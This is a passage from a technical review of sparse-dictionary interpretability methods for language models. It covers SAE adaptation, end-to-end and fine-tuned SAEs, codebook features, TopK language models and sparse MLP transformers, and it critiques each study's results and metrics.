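Gemma Scope is Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2. Chen and colleagues trained their adapters on 15 million tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, and tested them on another million. They varied the dictionary size, L0, layer and adapter rank. The adapters reduced the loss increase by at least 30%, and sometimes by 55%, leaving an increase of between 0.01 and 0.17. Higher ranks reliably gave better results, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped, so longer training might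 have helped.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of model size on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 70. The improvement was greater for larger models. It was also greater at low L0 and for small dictionaries. They suggest that in all these cases the SAE may have degraded the model more before adaptation, leaving more room for improvement.

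An adapter on only the layer after the SAE gave much of the benefit of adapting all the layers. Most of the improvement came on tokens where the loss with the SAE inserted was already low. Both findings are consistent with a simple correction to the reconstruction as it enters the later layers, like the change in weight from 1 to 1.25. They provide little evidence that the model reorganised its computation around the latents.

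### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had already used the same objective with the roles reversed. They froze the language model and trained the SAE to preserve its predictions. The loss for these end-to-end SAEs is the KL divergence plus an L1 penalty and does not include reconstruction error. The researchers were concerned that an ordinary SAE uses latents to represent any large variation in the hidden states, even if the language model makes little use of it.

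Among SAEs with 46,080 latents trained on GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs increased the model's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did at equal L0, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Training the ordinary SAEs on twice as much data, or with larger dictionaries, did not noticeably reduce the difference in loss.

An end-to-end SAE can produce vectors quite unlike the original hidden states, as long as the later layers produce the same predictions from them. Braun and colleagues found that the hidden states in later layers also differed from the original ones, so the model may have reached its predictions by a different computation. SAEs trained from different seeds learned quite different latents. Many dictionaries can apparently preserve the same predictions, so the KL loss alone does not determine which features an SAE finds.

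To keep the computation closer to the original, they added the reconstruction errors at all later layers to the loss. The table compares SAEs on the same layer that increase the loss by similar amounts. Its last column gives the average length of the reconstructions relative to the hidden states, leaving out the first token of each passage.

| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Loss increase | Relative length |
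|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 92% |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 31% |
| KL divergence and later reconstruction errors | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 56% |

All three also include an L1 penalty. The reconstructions can be very short because GPT-2's normalisation restores much of the lost length. With the added errors, the later hidden states stayed almost as close to the original ones as with an ordinary SAE, and different seeds again led to similar latents.

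Unlike adapting later layers, end-to-end training changes the latents. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for "led by", "goes by", "killed by" and similar phrases, while the SAE trained with the added errors had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. In another layer, one cluster contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE but only two from the other SAE. The latents in this cluster pointed away from a direction that the other SAE reconstructed poorly except at the first token. Braun and colleagues found that this direction had little functional importance.

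Fewer latents for "by" could mean that the SAE has stopped splitting one feature into many, or that it has merged features that are separate in the model. Automated interpretability scores don't show which happened. At similar L0, ordinary SAEs and SAEs trained with the added errors had the same scores. At similar loss increases, the SAEs trained with the errors scored 0.08 and 0.10 higher in two of three layers, but the ordinary SAEs in those layers had about twice the L0.

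### Training time

Chen and colleagues compared adaptation with end-to-end training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using TopK SAEs with an L0 of 64. They copied an ordinary SAE after each tenth of its training and adapted all the layers of the language model to each copy. The table shows the training time needed to reach a given cross-entropy with the SAE inserted. Without an SAE, the cross-entropy is 2.476 for Gemma and 2.548 for Llama.

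| Model | Cross-entropy with the SAE | Adapted model | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 hours | 37 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.55 | 107 hours | Not reached |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 hours | 96 hours |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | Not reached | 213 hours |

Adaptation was 3 to 20 times as fast as end-to-end training on Gemma and 2 to 10 times as fast on Llama. End-to-end training needs gradients through the language model on every batch, for billions of tokens, while adaptation needs them only for the last 15 million tokens on Gemma or 100 million on Llama. On Llama, however, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the adapted model.

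The 12-hour results on Gemma probably come from an SAE that was only a tenth of the way through training. An ordinary SAE without adaptation took 59 hours to reach 2.60 and never reached 2.59. The compute saving is impressive, but adaptation makes the loss increase a poorer guide to the dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE's latents keep changing long after its reconstructions are good, so adaptation can give a low loss increase to an SAE whose latents would still have changed a lot with further training.

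Chen and colleagues also estimate that their method is about ten million times as fast as training a model and SAE together from scratch. They divide the 6 trillion tokens used to train Gemma-2-2B by their own 15 million, which gives 400,000, and then multiply by about 33 because they trained at most 3% of the weights. This multiplication exaggerates the saving, since each training step still runs the whole model and passes gradients through much of it.

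### A short fine-tune of the SAE

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, asked whether an SAE needs end-to-end training from the start. He trained SAEs on reconstruction error as usual and switched to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

loss = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL divergence)

For each batch, he set α to the reconstruction error divided by the KL divergence. If the reconstruction error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, α is 200 and each term contributes 1 to the loss. The total stays equal to the reconstruction error, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training keeps roughly the right strength. Without such an adjustment, the balance between the two terms would depend heavily on the model and layer, because the reconstruction error ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the KL divergence.

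The short fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the loss increase. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160 in about half the time. At an L0 of 20 it did worse and had not converged. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this kind of fine-tuning can also help transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP blocks.

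Karvonen also compared fine-tuning the SAE with Chen and colleagues' method of adapting the language model, using one TopK SAE with an L0 of 80. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting all the model's layers and much better than adapting only the later ones. His adapters had a rank of 16, and Chen and colleagues found that higher ranks do better, so the small difference may not hold in general.

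Karvonen also found that the gains from these methods largely overlap. A small linear or MLP correction after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning, but adding one to an SAE that he had already fine-tuned brought little more. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's own weights gave over half the benefit. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained to minimize reconstruction error share a simple, easily corrected flaw, which each method removes in a different way. If so, most of the improvement from adapting a language model does not require changing the language model.

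The corrected SAEs had mixed results on SAEBench. Fine-tuning clearly improved ReLU SAEs on sparse probing and RAVEL but lowered their scores on spurious correlation removal. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, the two tests that Chanin later advised researchers to abandon, and getting worse on RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that the ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because of shrinkage.

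Full end-to-end training did noticeably worse on RAVEL, absorption and both tests that Chanin rejects, although the loss increase was similar. One possible cause is that end-to-end training has to process whole passages, so each batch contains related tokens instead of a shuffled mixture. Karvonen found that a larger batch made little difference during the short fine-tune, but he did not try this for full end-to-end training. He also considers the possibility that end-to-end latents reflect the model's computation more accurately, and that the computation itself is too entangled to score well on these tests. Either way, an SAE can preserve the model's predictions better while separating labelled concepts less well.

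### Several SAEs at once

A short fine-tune of one SAE corrects errors at one place in the model. Chen and colleagues also inserted several SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once and adapted all the model's layers on 15 million tokens. The SAEs came from a public collection, and each had 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50. The table gives the compound loss, which here is the cross-entropy itself with all the SAEs inserted.

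| SAEs inserted | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With seven SAEs, adaptation lowered the model's loss from 7.83 to 2.78, which is a drop in perplexity from about 2,500 to 16. Before adaptation, the model with five SAEs predicted worse than a model that uses only token frequencies. Seven SAEs harmed predictions less than five did, presumably because the two sets were at different layers. With fifteen SAEs, the model still predicted very poorly after adaptation.

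Researchers who trace circuits through several SAEs usually add back each SAE's reconstruction error to keep the model working, and those errors become uninterpretable parts of the circuit. If adapting the model lowered the compound loss enough, they could leave the errors out, which is the strongest practical argument for adapting it.

A low compound loss could still depend on that exact set of SAEs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a check for transcoders trained on KL divergence. It compares replacing one MLP at a time with replacing all of them. When all are replaced, each transcoder receives either the original model's hidden states or states that contain errors from earlier transcoders. If the transcoders reproduced each MLP's computation exactly, the results would be similar. For an adapted model, researchers could insert only one or three of the seven SAEs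 and see whether the loss stays low. If it rises, the adapters have learned to compensate for the combined errors of all seven.

### Better use of latents or better latents

Adapters in the layers before an SAE can shift the hidden states that the SAE encodes. Each adapter changes its matrix's output along only a few directions, but the effects of many adapters combine as they pass through the model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) points out that the shift depends on the input and, across inputs, may cover substantially more directions than the adapter's rank.

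The latents could become cleaner as a result, but the KL loss does not optimize for this. In the earlier example of pigs and mammals, absorption causes no reconstruction error, so inserting the SAE leaves the predictions unchanged. The KL divergence is therefore already zero, and the adapters receive no gradient to undo the absorption. The same applies to any merging or splitting of features that does not affect the predictions.

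Where the SAE does lose information, adaptation could make the latents harder to interpret. A frozen SAE cannot learn a new latent for a feature it lacks, so the model has to express that feature through existing latents. Suppose the SAE has no direction for "formal writing", which would help predict the next token. An adapted layer could slightly strengthen the "scientific citation" latent in formal passages, and later layers could use the difference. The predictions would improve, but the latent's old description would no longer be complete. Low ranks and short training limit such changes but don't rule them out. Comparing when and how strongly the latents fire before and after adaptation would reveal them.

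Chen and colleagues tested an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with and without adapters on all layers, and report an improvement on SAEBench. Their metrics were automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Sparse probing and absorption are the most relevant of these, given Chanin's audit and the weakness of automated scores at detecting merged features. Chen and colleagues used the same SAE for both models and did not include Lai and Heimersheim's control of fitting new SAEs to each model.

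SAEBench mostly doesn't measure how latents affect next-token predictions, so Chen and colleagues also devised a steering test, and the adapted model did better on it. With the SAE inserted, the adapted model also did better on MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The researchers report no harm to the model's general capabilities. These gains could all come from later layers processing the SAE's reconstruction more accurately.

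In a summary for general readers, Chen and colleagues say they aim to train the model to use the SAE's concepts more faithfully, and that this gives more confidence about what the modified model is doing. That claim is reasonable for the adapted model with the SAE left in place, because its later layers receive only the reconstruction. It is less informative about the original model, which is the model many researchers want to understand. Shi and colleagues likewise distinguish identifying a feature from finding a substitute that preserves the network's behaviour, and the loss increase measures only the substitute.

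## Language models whose hidden states are sparse codes

A model adapted to a frozen SAE still loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some researchers avoid this by training the model so that a block or layer passes on only a sparse code. Such a model has no original hidden state to reconstruct, so there is no increase in loss from reconstruction to measure. To measure how much the sparse code worsens prediction, researchers have to compare the model's next-token loss with that of an ordinary model.

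Two designs use sparse codes as hidden states. Codebook features, from 2023, replace the output of an attention head or MLP block with the sum of a few learned vectors. TopK language models, from 2025, keep the largest entries of the hidden state and set the rest to zero. Both studies compared their codes with single neurons of ordinary models but not with the latents of a post-hoc SAE, so they can't show directly that training the code into the model separates features better.

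### Choosing and adding codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added codebooks to pretrained transformers and fine-tuned the result. A codebook is a list of learned vectors, usually 10,000, called codes. It compares an incoming vector with every code by cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both vectors' lengths) and outputs the sum of the k most similar codes.

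Suppose a codebook has two codes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and receives the vector (2, 0.4), which the SAE in the first worked example rebuilt as (2, 0). The vector's cosine similarities to the codes are 0.98 and 0.20. With k = 1 the codebook outputs (1, 0). With k = 2 it outputs (1, 1), because it adds every chosen code with a weight of 1, however weak the match. Multiplying the vector by ten doesn't change either output.

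Codes are either on or off, so a code cannot mean A at strength 1 and B at strength 2, as a latent can. This removes one way for joint training to merge features. Tamkin and colleagues make this argument, but concede that one code may stand for several features, or several codes together for one. They think the simple selection rule makes such combinations hard to produce, but when k is fixed, the loss does not discourage them.

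The bottleneck lets little information through at each point where it applies. Choosing 8 of 10,000 codes conveys about 91 bits, whereas an attention head in the larger model normally outputs 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits at 16 bits each.

The hidden state as a whole is much less sparse. The codebooks are applied to the outputs of attention heads or MLP blocks before these are added to the residual stream, so the method gives a short description of each output but not of their sum. With 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 8 codes per head, the hidden state for each token includes 3,072 active codes by the last layer, plus the outputs of 24 MLP blocks if those have no codebooks.

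### Training through a discrete choice

A small change to the incoming vector usually leaves the choice of codes unchanged, so the codebook provides no useful gradient. Tamkin and colleagues used a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator. During the backward pass, it treats the codebook as if it had output its input unchanged. The gradient reaches the chosen codes and the earlier layers, but not the other codes. This gradient is a crude estimate, because the codebook's real output doesn't change until another code becomes a better match. The method still worked in models with a codebook in each of 24 layers.

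The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus the mean squared difference between the codebook's input and output. The second term limits the size of the codes. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, and without this term the codes often grew until training became unstable.

The second loss term trains only the codes. Tamkin and colleagues blocked its gradient from reaching the rest of the model because that gradient damaged the model's performance. In Lai and Heimersheim's method, by contrast, the reconstruction error reshapes the hidden states. A codebook model adapts only to predict the next token through the bottleneck, so training does not push it to shrink its hidden states.

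### A test with 100 known states

Tamkin and colleagues wanted features they could check, so they built a finite state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states. It had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each led to 10 others with equal probability. They trained a model on sequences of these states, split into digits, so that 18, 00, 39 became six tokens. The model had four layers and hidden states of 128 entries. To predict a permitted next state, it had to identify the current state from two digits.

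The table shows how often the model's moves were permitted. Random guessing would give 10%. The codebooks also differed in size, from 2,000 to 20,000 codes.

| Codebooks on | Active codes (k) | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 91.5% |
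| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 95.8% |

With codebooks everywhere, the model came close to its original performance only with k = 128 active codes, as many as the hidden state has entries. Tamkin and colleagues analysed the k = 1 version, which was the easiest to interpret but performed worst at the task.

In that version, some MLP codes fired on one particular state, and others on a state followed by a particular digit. There are 686 state-and-digit combinations, far more than the 128 entries of the MLP's output. Codes for single states had an average precision of 97.1%, where precision is the share of a code's firings that were on its state. The best neuron reached 70.5% precision when its threshold was set to catch the same share of cases.

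In a test over 500 random transitions, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active MLP codes with those of a different state, and the predicted next digits moved towards those of the new state. With the state-and-digit codes, the predictions became almost identical to the new state's. Changing the codes in only one MLP layer, or only in the attention heads, had much less effect.

In the later layers, fewer codes were specific to one state. States that shared a code tended to have similar next-digit probabilities, because cross-entropy puts little pressure on a model to distinguish states that lead to the same predictions. A shortage of codes can't explain the sharing, since the last MLP layer used only 247 of the 10,000 codes in its codebook. The sharing is a failure if the goal is one code per feature, but it may accurately reflect what the model still distinguishes at that depth.

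### Codebooks in language models

Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models, a one-layer model of children's stories with 21 million parameters and a 24-layer model with 410 million, which they trained on Wikipedia articles. On the stories, codebooks with k = 100 on the MLP matched the loss of an ordinary fine-tuned model, 1.57. On Wikipedia the cost was clear:

| Model | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
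|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 |
| Codebooks on MLPs, k = 100 | 3.03 |

With eight codes per head, the larger model predicted about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. It generated text at about a third of normal speed, or half of normal speed with a fast search for the best-matching codes.

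One of their ablations tests the effect of joint training by freezing the Wikipedia model and training only the codebooks. Next-token accuracy was 31% when the codebooks learned from the usual loss and 28% when they learned from reconstruction alone, compared with 46% when the model could adapt too. Adapting the model clearly reduces the accuracy lost to a harsh bottleneck. The experiment measures only accuracy, so it does not show whether the adapted model's codes were any cleaner than the frozen model's. Starting from random weights gave 39%, but that model was trained on only about half a billion tokens, too few for a fair test.

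To assess interpretability, Tamkin and colleagues again compared codes with neurons. They picked codes with a simple apparent meaning, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a search pattern for each. The codes matched these patterns with over 30% higher average precision than the best neuron in the network. They note that choosing interpretable codes to begin with biases the comparison in the codes' favour. Single neurons are also easy to outperform, since so many are polysemantic.

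Even a code with a clear meaning can fire on unexpected tokens. In the story model, a code for fighting might fire on "the" rather than on the adjacent word "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the model stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention.

They also steered both models. They looked for codes that fired on more than half the tokens of a passage, kept those that seemed to follow a topic, and switched them on at every token while the model generated text. They then used a word list to check whether the text mentioned the topic.

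| Topic (Wikipedia model) | No steering | One code replaced per head | All eight codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The changes affected only heads with a code for the topic, at most 18 of the model's 384. The steered text usually stayed grammatical, and the topic often appeared only where it fitted. But the word lists were broad ("player" and "league" counted as football), and the percentages come in steps of 2.5, so there were probably only about 40 texts per condition.

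### TopK language models

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) made the hidden state itself sparse. They did this because, when a post-hoc SAE has no latent for a concept, it is unclear whether the SAE failed to learn the concept or the language model doesn't represent it. On their project page, they ask why one shouldn't "put the SAE into the LM right from the start".

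At the end of each sparse layer, the model keeps the k largest entries of its output and sets the others to zero, as a TopK SAE does with its latents:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) if xᵢ is among the k largest entries, and 0 otherwise

Here f is a simple nonlinear function such as a ReLU. With k = 2, keeping the two largest entries turns the vector (0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 1.2, 0.9) into (0, 2.1, 0, 1.2, 0). Takahashi and colleagues treat each entry of the hidden state as a neuron and interpret it as they would a sparse autoencoder latent, without having to train an encoder or decoder.

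Training starts dense and becomes sparse gradually, which they call annealing. The output is

y = αf(x) + (1 − α)TopK(x)

where TopK(x) is the sparse vector defined above, and α falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. Halfway through that period, the example vector becomes (0.15, 2.1, 0, 1.2, 0.45), so entries outside the top two still pass at half strength. For the remaining four fifths of training they are exactly zero, and the model cannot hide information in them. Takahashi and colleagues say that annealing greatly improves convergence, but their three ablations vary k, the width and the number of dense layers, and none leaves annealing out.

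The last two layers stay dense. In an eight-layer model, perplexity was 19.40 when every layer was sparse, 17.06 with one dense layer at the end and 16.13 with two. The ordinary model reached 14.67. The dense layers can mix information freely, but their input is still the sparse hidden states from the layers below.

### What sparsity costs

Takahashi and colleagues trained Llama-style models, with and without the TopK rule, on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The sparse models used k = 64, which is 6% of the entries at width 1,024 and 3% at width 2,048. The last column of the table gives the difference in cross-entropy, calculated from the perplexities.

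| Width | Layers | Ordinary perplexity | TopK perplexity | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The gap between sparse and ordinary models grows with depth. Going from 8 to 24 layers lowered the cross-entropy of the ordinary models by about 0.2, but that of the sparse ones by only 0.06 to 0.08. At width 2,048, a sparse model with 24 layers predicted worse than an ordinary one with 8. This suggests that the gap would be wider for larger models, which are usually deeper.

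Takahashi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance", and describe the accuracies of their largest model as within a few points of the ordinary one. Their own results contradict this:

| Test (width 2,048, 24 layers) | Chance | Ordinary | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 25% | 64.06% | 32.62% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder ones) | 25% | 29.52% | 21.42% |
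| HellaSwag | 25% | 37.49% | 27.90% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | near 0% | 38.81% | 35.11% |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 50% | 53.20% | 52.33% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 25% | 25.40% | 27.80% |

The sparse model lost about four fifths of the ordinary model's lead over chance on ARC-Easy and most of it on HellaSwag. Its scores on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA stayed close to the ordinary model's, but the ordinary model was barely better than chance on both. LAMBADA is the only benchmark where the ordinary model clearly could do the task and the sparse model did only slightly worse.

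Higher perplexity doesn't fully explain the drop. The eight-layer sparse model of width 2,048 had a slightly lower perplexity than the 16-layer ordinary model of width 1,024, yet it scored 34% on ARC-Easy, while the ordinary model scored 56%. On Wikipedia text, the largest model's perplexity nearly doubled, from 11.73 to 21.98. The sparse models may generalize less well to text unlike their training data.

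Making a sparse model wider can offset its higher perplexity. In a Japanese conference paper that was not peer reviewed, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (March 2026) compared sparse models of width 3,072 with ordinary ones of width 1,024. For 24 layers, the results table lists 2.246 for the sparse model and 2.465 for the ordinary one. It labels these values as perplexities, but 2.465 is the natural logarithm of 11.76, the ordinary model's perplexity in the first paper. The sparse model's perplexity is therefore about 9.45, close to the 9.33 of the earlier ordinary model of width 2,048. On these figures, a 24-layer sparse model needs to be about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary one to predict equally well.

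The wide sparse model still did poorly on ARC-Easy, scoring 47% compared with 57% for the ordinary model a third as wide. Averaged over all six tests, the gap was about one point. The same ordinary model's HellaSwag score rose from 32% to 37% between the papers, so the scoring seems to have changed, which makes these accuracies hard to compare with the earlier ones.

### The trade-off curve over k

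The counterpart of an SAE's frontier is a curve that relates k to the language model's own perplexity. Takahashi and colleagues measured it on the eight-layer model of width 1,024:

| k | Perplexity | Rise in cross-entropy over the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.75 | 0.245 |
| 16 | 17.32 | 0.166 |
| 32 | 16.55 | 0.121 |
| 64 | 16.13 | 0.095 |
| 128 | 15.91 | 0.081 |
| 256 | 15.89 | 0.080 |
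| 512 | 15.81 | 0.075 |

The curve is steep below 32 and almost flat above 64. Even when half of the entries can be active, the cross-entropy is still 0.075 higher than the ordinary model's.

The remaining rise may have little to do with sparsity. If f is a ReLU, it removes every negative entry, which could easily be half of all entries, and k = 512 then removes hardly any more. An ordinary hidden state can use both signs, so the ban on negative entries may cause most of the remaining rise. Going from 512 active entries to 64 adds only 0.02. Training a model with the ReLU but no limit on k would settle this, and a function that allows negative values might reduce the rise considerably in sparse models.

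The same ablation includes test accuracies, but they are unusable because the six scores for k = 128 are identical to the ordinary model's, and those for k = 8 are identical to those for k = 64.

### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Takahashi and colleagues used two measures of how specialised a neuron is. Token entropy measures how widely its activity is spread over the vocabulary. For each token d, let μ(d) be the neuron's total activation on that token, divided by the length of the corpus. Then

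p(d) = μ(d)/Σμ  token entropy = −Σ p(d) log p(d)

Assuming a natural logarithm, a neuron's entropy ranges from 0, when it fires on only one token, to 10.4, when its activity is spread evenly over all 32,000 tokens.

In the ordinary 24-layer models, token entropy was about 9.4 in the first layers, fell sharply around the sixth and rose again to between 8 and 9. In the sparse layers it stayed between 6 and 7. An entropy of 9.4 corresponds to an even spread over about 12,000 tokens, and 6.5 to about 670. The sparse model of width 2,048 has nearly the same perplexity as the ordinary one of width 1,024, so its lower entropy isn't a result of having learned less. The ordinary models' values are less certain because their hidden states contain negative entries, for which p is not a probability.

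However, low token entropy is weak evidence of separated features, because a neuron that detects a single word has very low entropy, while one that detects sarcasm should fire on many different words. The sparse layers also have about the same token entropy at every depth, a pattern Heap and colleagues found in randomised models but not in trained ones. The two studies measured different things, so the similarity doesn't show that the sparse layers learned nothing, but an untrained TopK model would be a valuable control.

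Semantic entropy is meant to capture meaning. For each neuron, Takahashi and colleagues select the tokens with high average activation and compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair. They weight each pair by the frequency of its two tokens, sort the similarities into 1,000 bins, and calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution. Semantic entropy was 4.3 to 4.4 bits in the ordinary models and 3.0 to 3.7 bits in the sparse layers. Both entropies rose sharply in the two dense layers at the end.

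However, this formula measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. Suppose one neuron fires on "Monday", "Tuesday" and "January", with similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. With equal weights, its semantic entropy is 0.92 bits. Another neuron fires on three unrelated words whose similarities all fall into the same bin near zero. Its semantic entropy is 0, so it counts as more coherent than the first neuron.

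The score also depends on the number of selected tokens. Four tokens form only six pairs, whose entropy cannot exceed 2.6 bits, so a neuron that fires strongly on fewer tokens will tend to score lower whether or not those tokens are related. Automated interpretability scores or sparse probing would have been better tests, with a post-hoc SAE on the ordinary model as the comparison.

### Steering and tracing single neurons

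Takahashi and colleagues chose neurons with low semantic entropy and labelled them by hand from their top tokens. They then added a constant of 5 to 30 to one neuron at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time". Increasing a neuron labelled "science" produced a story about scientists trying to understand a changing world. Increasing one labelled "number" produced a string of number words with almost no grammar. The "work" neuron produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and a huge engine, which fits only one sense of the word.

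These examples show that a single neuron can influence the text. They are weaker evidence than the codebook results because they include no success rates and no comparison with steering an ordinary model.

A more distinctive use of a TopK model is to trace neurons through training. Neuron 894, for example, is the same coordinate at every checkpoint and in every layer, whereas a researcher who fits an SAE to each saved checkpoint has to match up latents that may differ because of the random seed. Takahashi and colleagues followed this neuron's response to the word "work". For about the first 1,000 training steps, it responded selectively only in the lower layers, and later it did so in almost all of them.

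Annealing lasted for the first 4,000 of the 20,000 steps, so at step 1,000 the entries outside the top 64 still passed at 75% strength. The early part of this history therefore took place in a mostly dense model. The residual stream also carries each coordinate from one layer to the next, which makes it less surprising that the same neuron responds throughout. This history covers only one neuron and one word in one training run, and nobody has reported whether a run with a different seed would also develop a neuron for "work".

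### A dictionary no wider than the hidden state

The biggest difference between a TopK language model and an SAE is the size of the dictionary. The GPT-2 SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 latents, roughly 43 times the 768 entries in the hidden state, with 32 active at once. A TopK model of width 1,024 has only 1,024 neurons per layer.

A language model surely needs more than 1,024 features, so the sparse layers must leave some out or represent them as combinations of neurons. Up to 64 neurons can be active together, which allows many combinations, so the model can still use superposition. The model is trained on cross-entropy alone, and Bricken and colleagues' example of the polysemantic neuron applies exactly when neurons are scarce.

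This weakens the original argument for the method. If no neuron in a TopK model responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, a badly trained SAE can't be the reason. But the model may represent the bridge with a combination of neurons that are also used in many other combinations. To find that combination, a researcher would have to fit an SAE to the sparse hidden states.

With eight layers and k = 64, widening the hidden state from 1,024 to 4,096 lowered perplexity from 16.13 to 10.16, but widening it further to 8,192 left it about the same. Wider models also need much more compute and memory, because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the width.

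### Wider codes inside the MLP

Putting the sparse code inside the MLP takes fewer weights, since the MLP's weights grow only in proportion to its number of neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. The model's residual stream is dense and has 256 entries. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, 32 times as many, and only the 8 most active can contribute to its output.

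They trained 35 models with different widths and values of k, all from the same random seed, and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.696 × M⁻⁰·⁰³⁸ × K⁻⁰·⁰¹⁵

M is the number of MLP neurons divided by 256, and K is the number that can be active. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide cancels the rise. Widening the MLP is thus a fairly efficient way to offset the effect of sparsity in small models with sparse MLPs. However, all these models had the same depth, and depth made sparsity harmful in the TopK language models.

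They also computed automated interpretability scores for 100 neurons from each model, with controls that Takahashi and colleagues' tests lacked. The sparse model scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.67 for one with equally wide MLPs. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons are clearly easier to describe, and neither weaker performance nor extra width explains the difference. But they again compared against neurons, and an SAE trained on the ordinary model might have scored just as well.

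Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether a post-hoc SAE can find a sparse code that the model is known to use. Every MLP output in their model is a sum of at most 8 vectors from a list of 8,192. They trained a TopK SAE with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8 on the outputs of the third MLP. The cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest decoder direction averaged 0.47. Two random dictionaries of this size would average about 0.24, and perfect recovery would give 1.

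The SAE rebuilt the outputs well, with a normalised reconstruction error of 0.038, but it used largely different directions. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, scored 0.71 with an error of 0.01. The SAE's score stayed between 0.37 and 0.47 with other values of k and other types of sparsity, with three seeds per setting.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a post-hoc SAE can miss the code a model computes with, even when the dictionary size and L0 are right. The evidence comes from the outputs of one MLP in a very small model, whose neurons may not each represent a single feature. When the code is built into the model, however, researchers can read it directly instead of having to recover it.

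## The ParityTransformer, a model with a fixed sparse dictionary in each layer

The ParityTransformer is a GPT-2-style model with a sparse bottleneck before every MLP and a dictionary 16 to 128 times as large as the hidden state. Mack and colleagues compared its latents with those of post-hoc SAEs, whereas the codebook and TopK studies compared their sparse codes with single neurons. This makes it the most direct test so far of a built-in sparse bottleneck. Its latents did better than post-hoc ones on feature absorption, circuit edits and steering, but worse on automated interpretability. However, the circuit tests favoured the built-in latents in ways unrelated to feature separation. Training the model took roughly ten times as much compute as training an ordinary model to the same loss.

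### Why a wide learned dictionary is expensive

A learned bottleneck stores an encoder row and a decoder direction for every latent. With 32,768 latents and hidden states of 2,048 entries, it has 134 million weights per layer. In a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion weights, the bottlenecks would add 3.2 billion.

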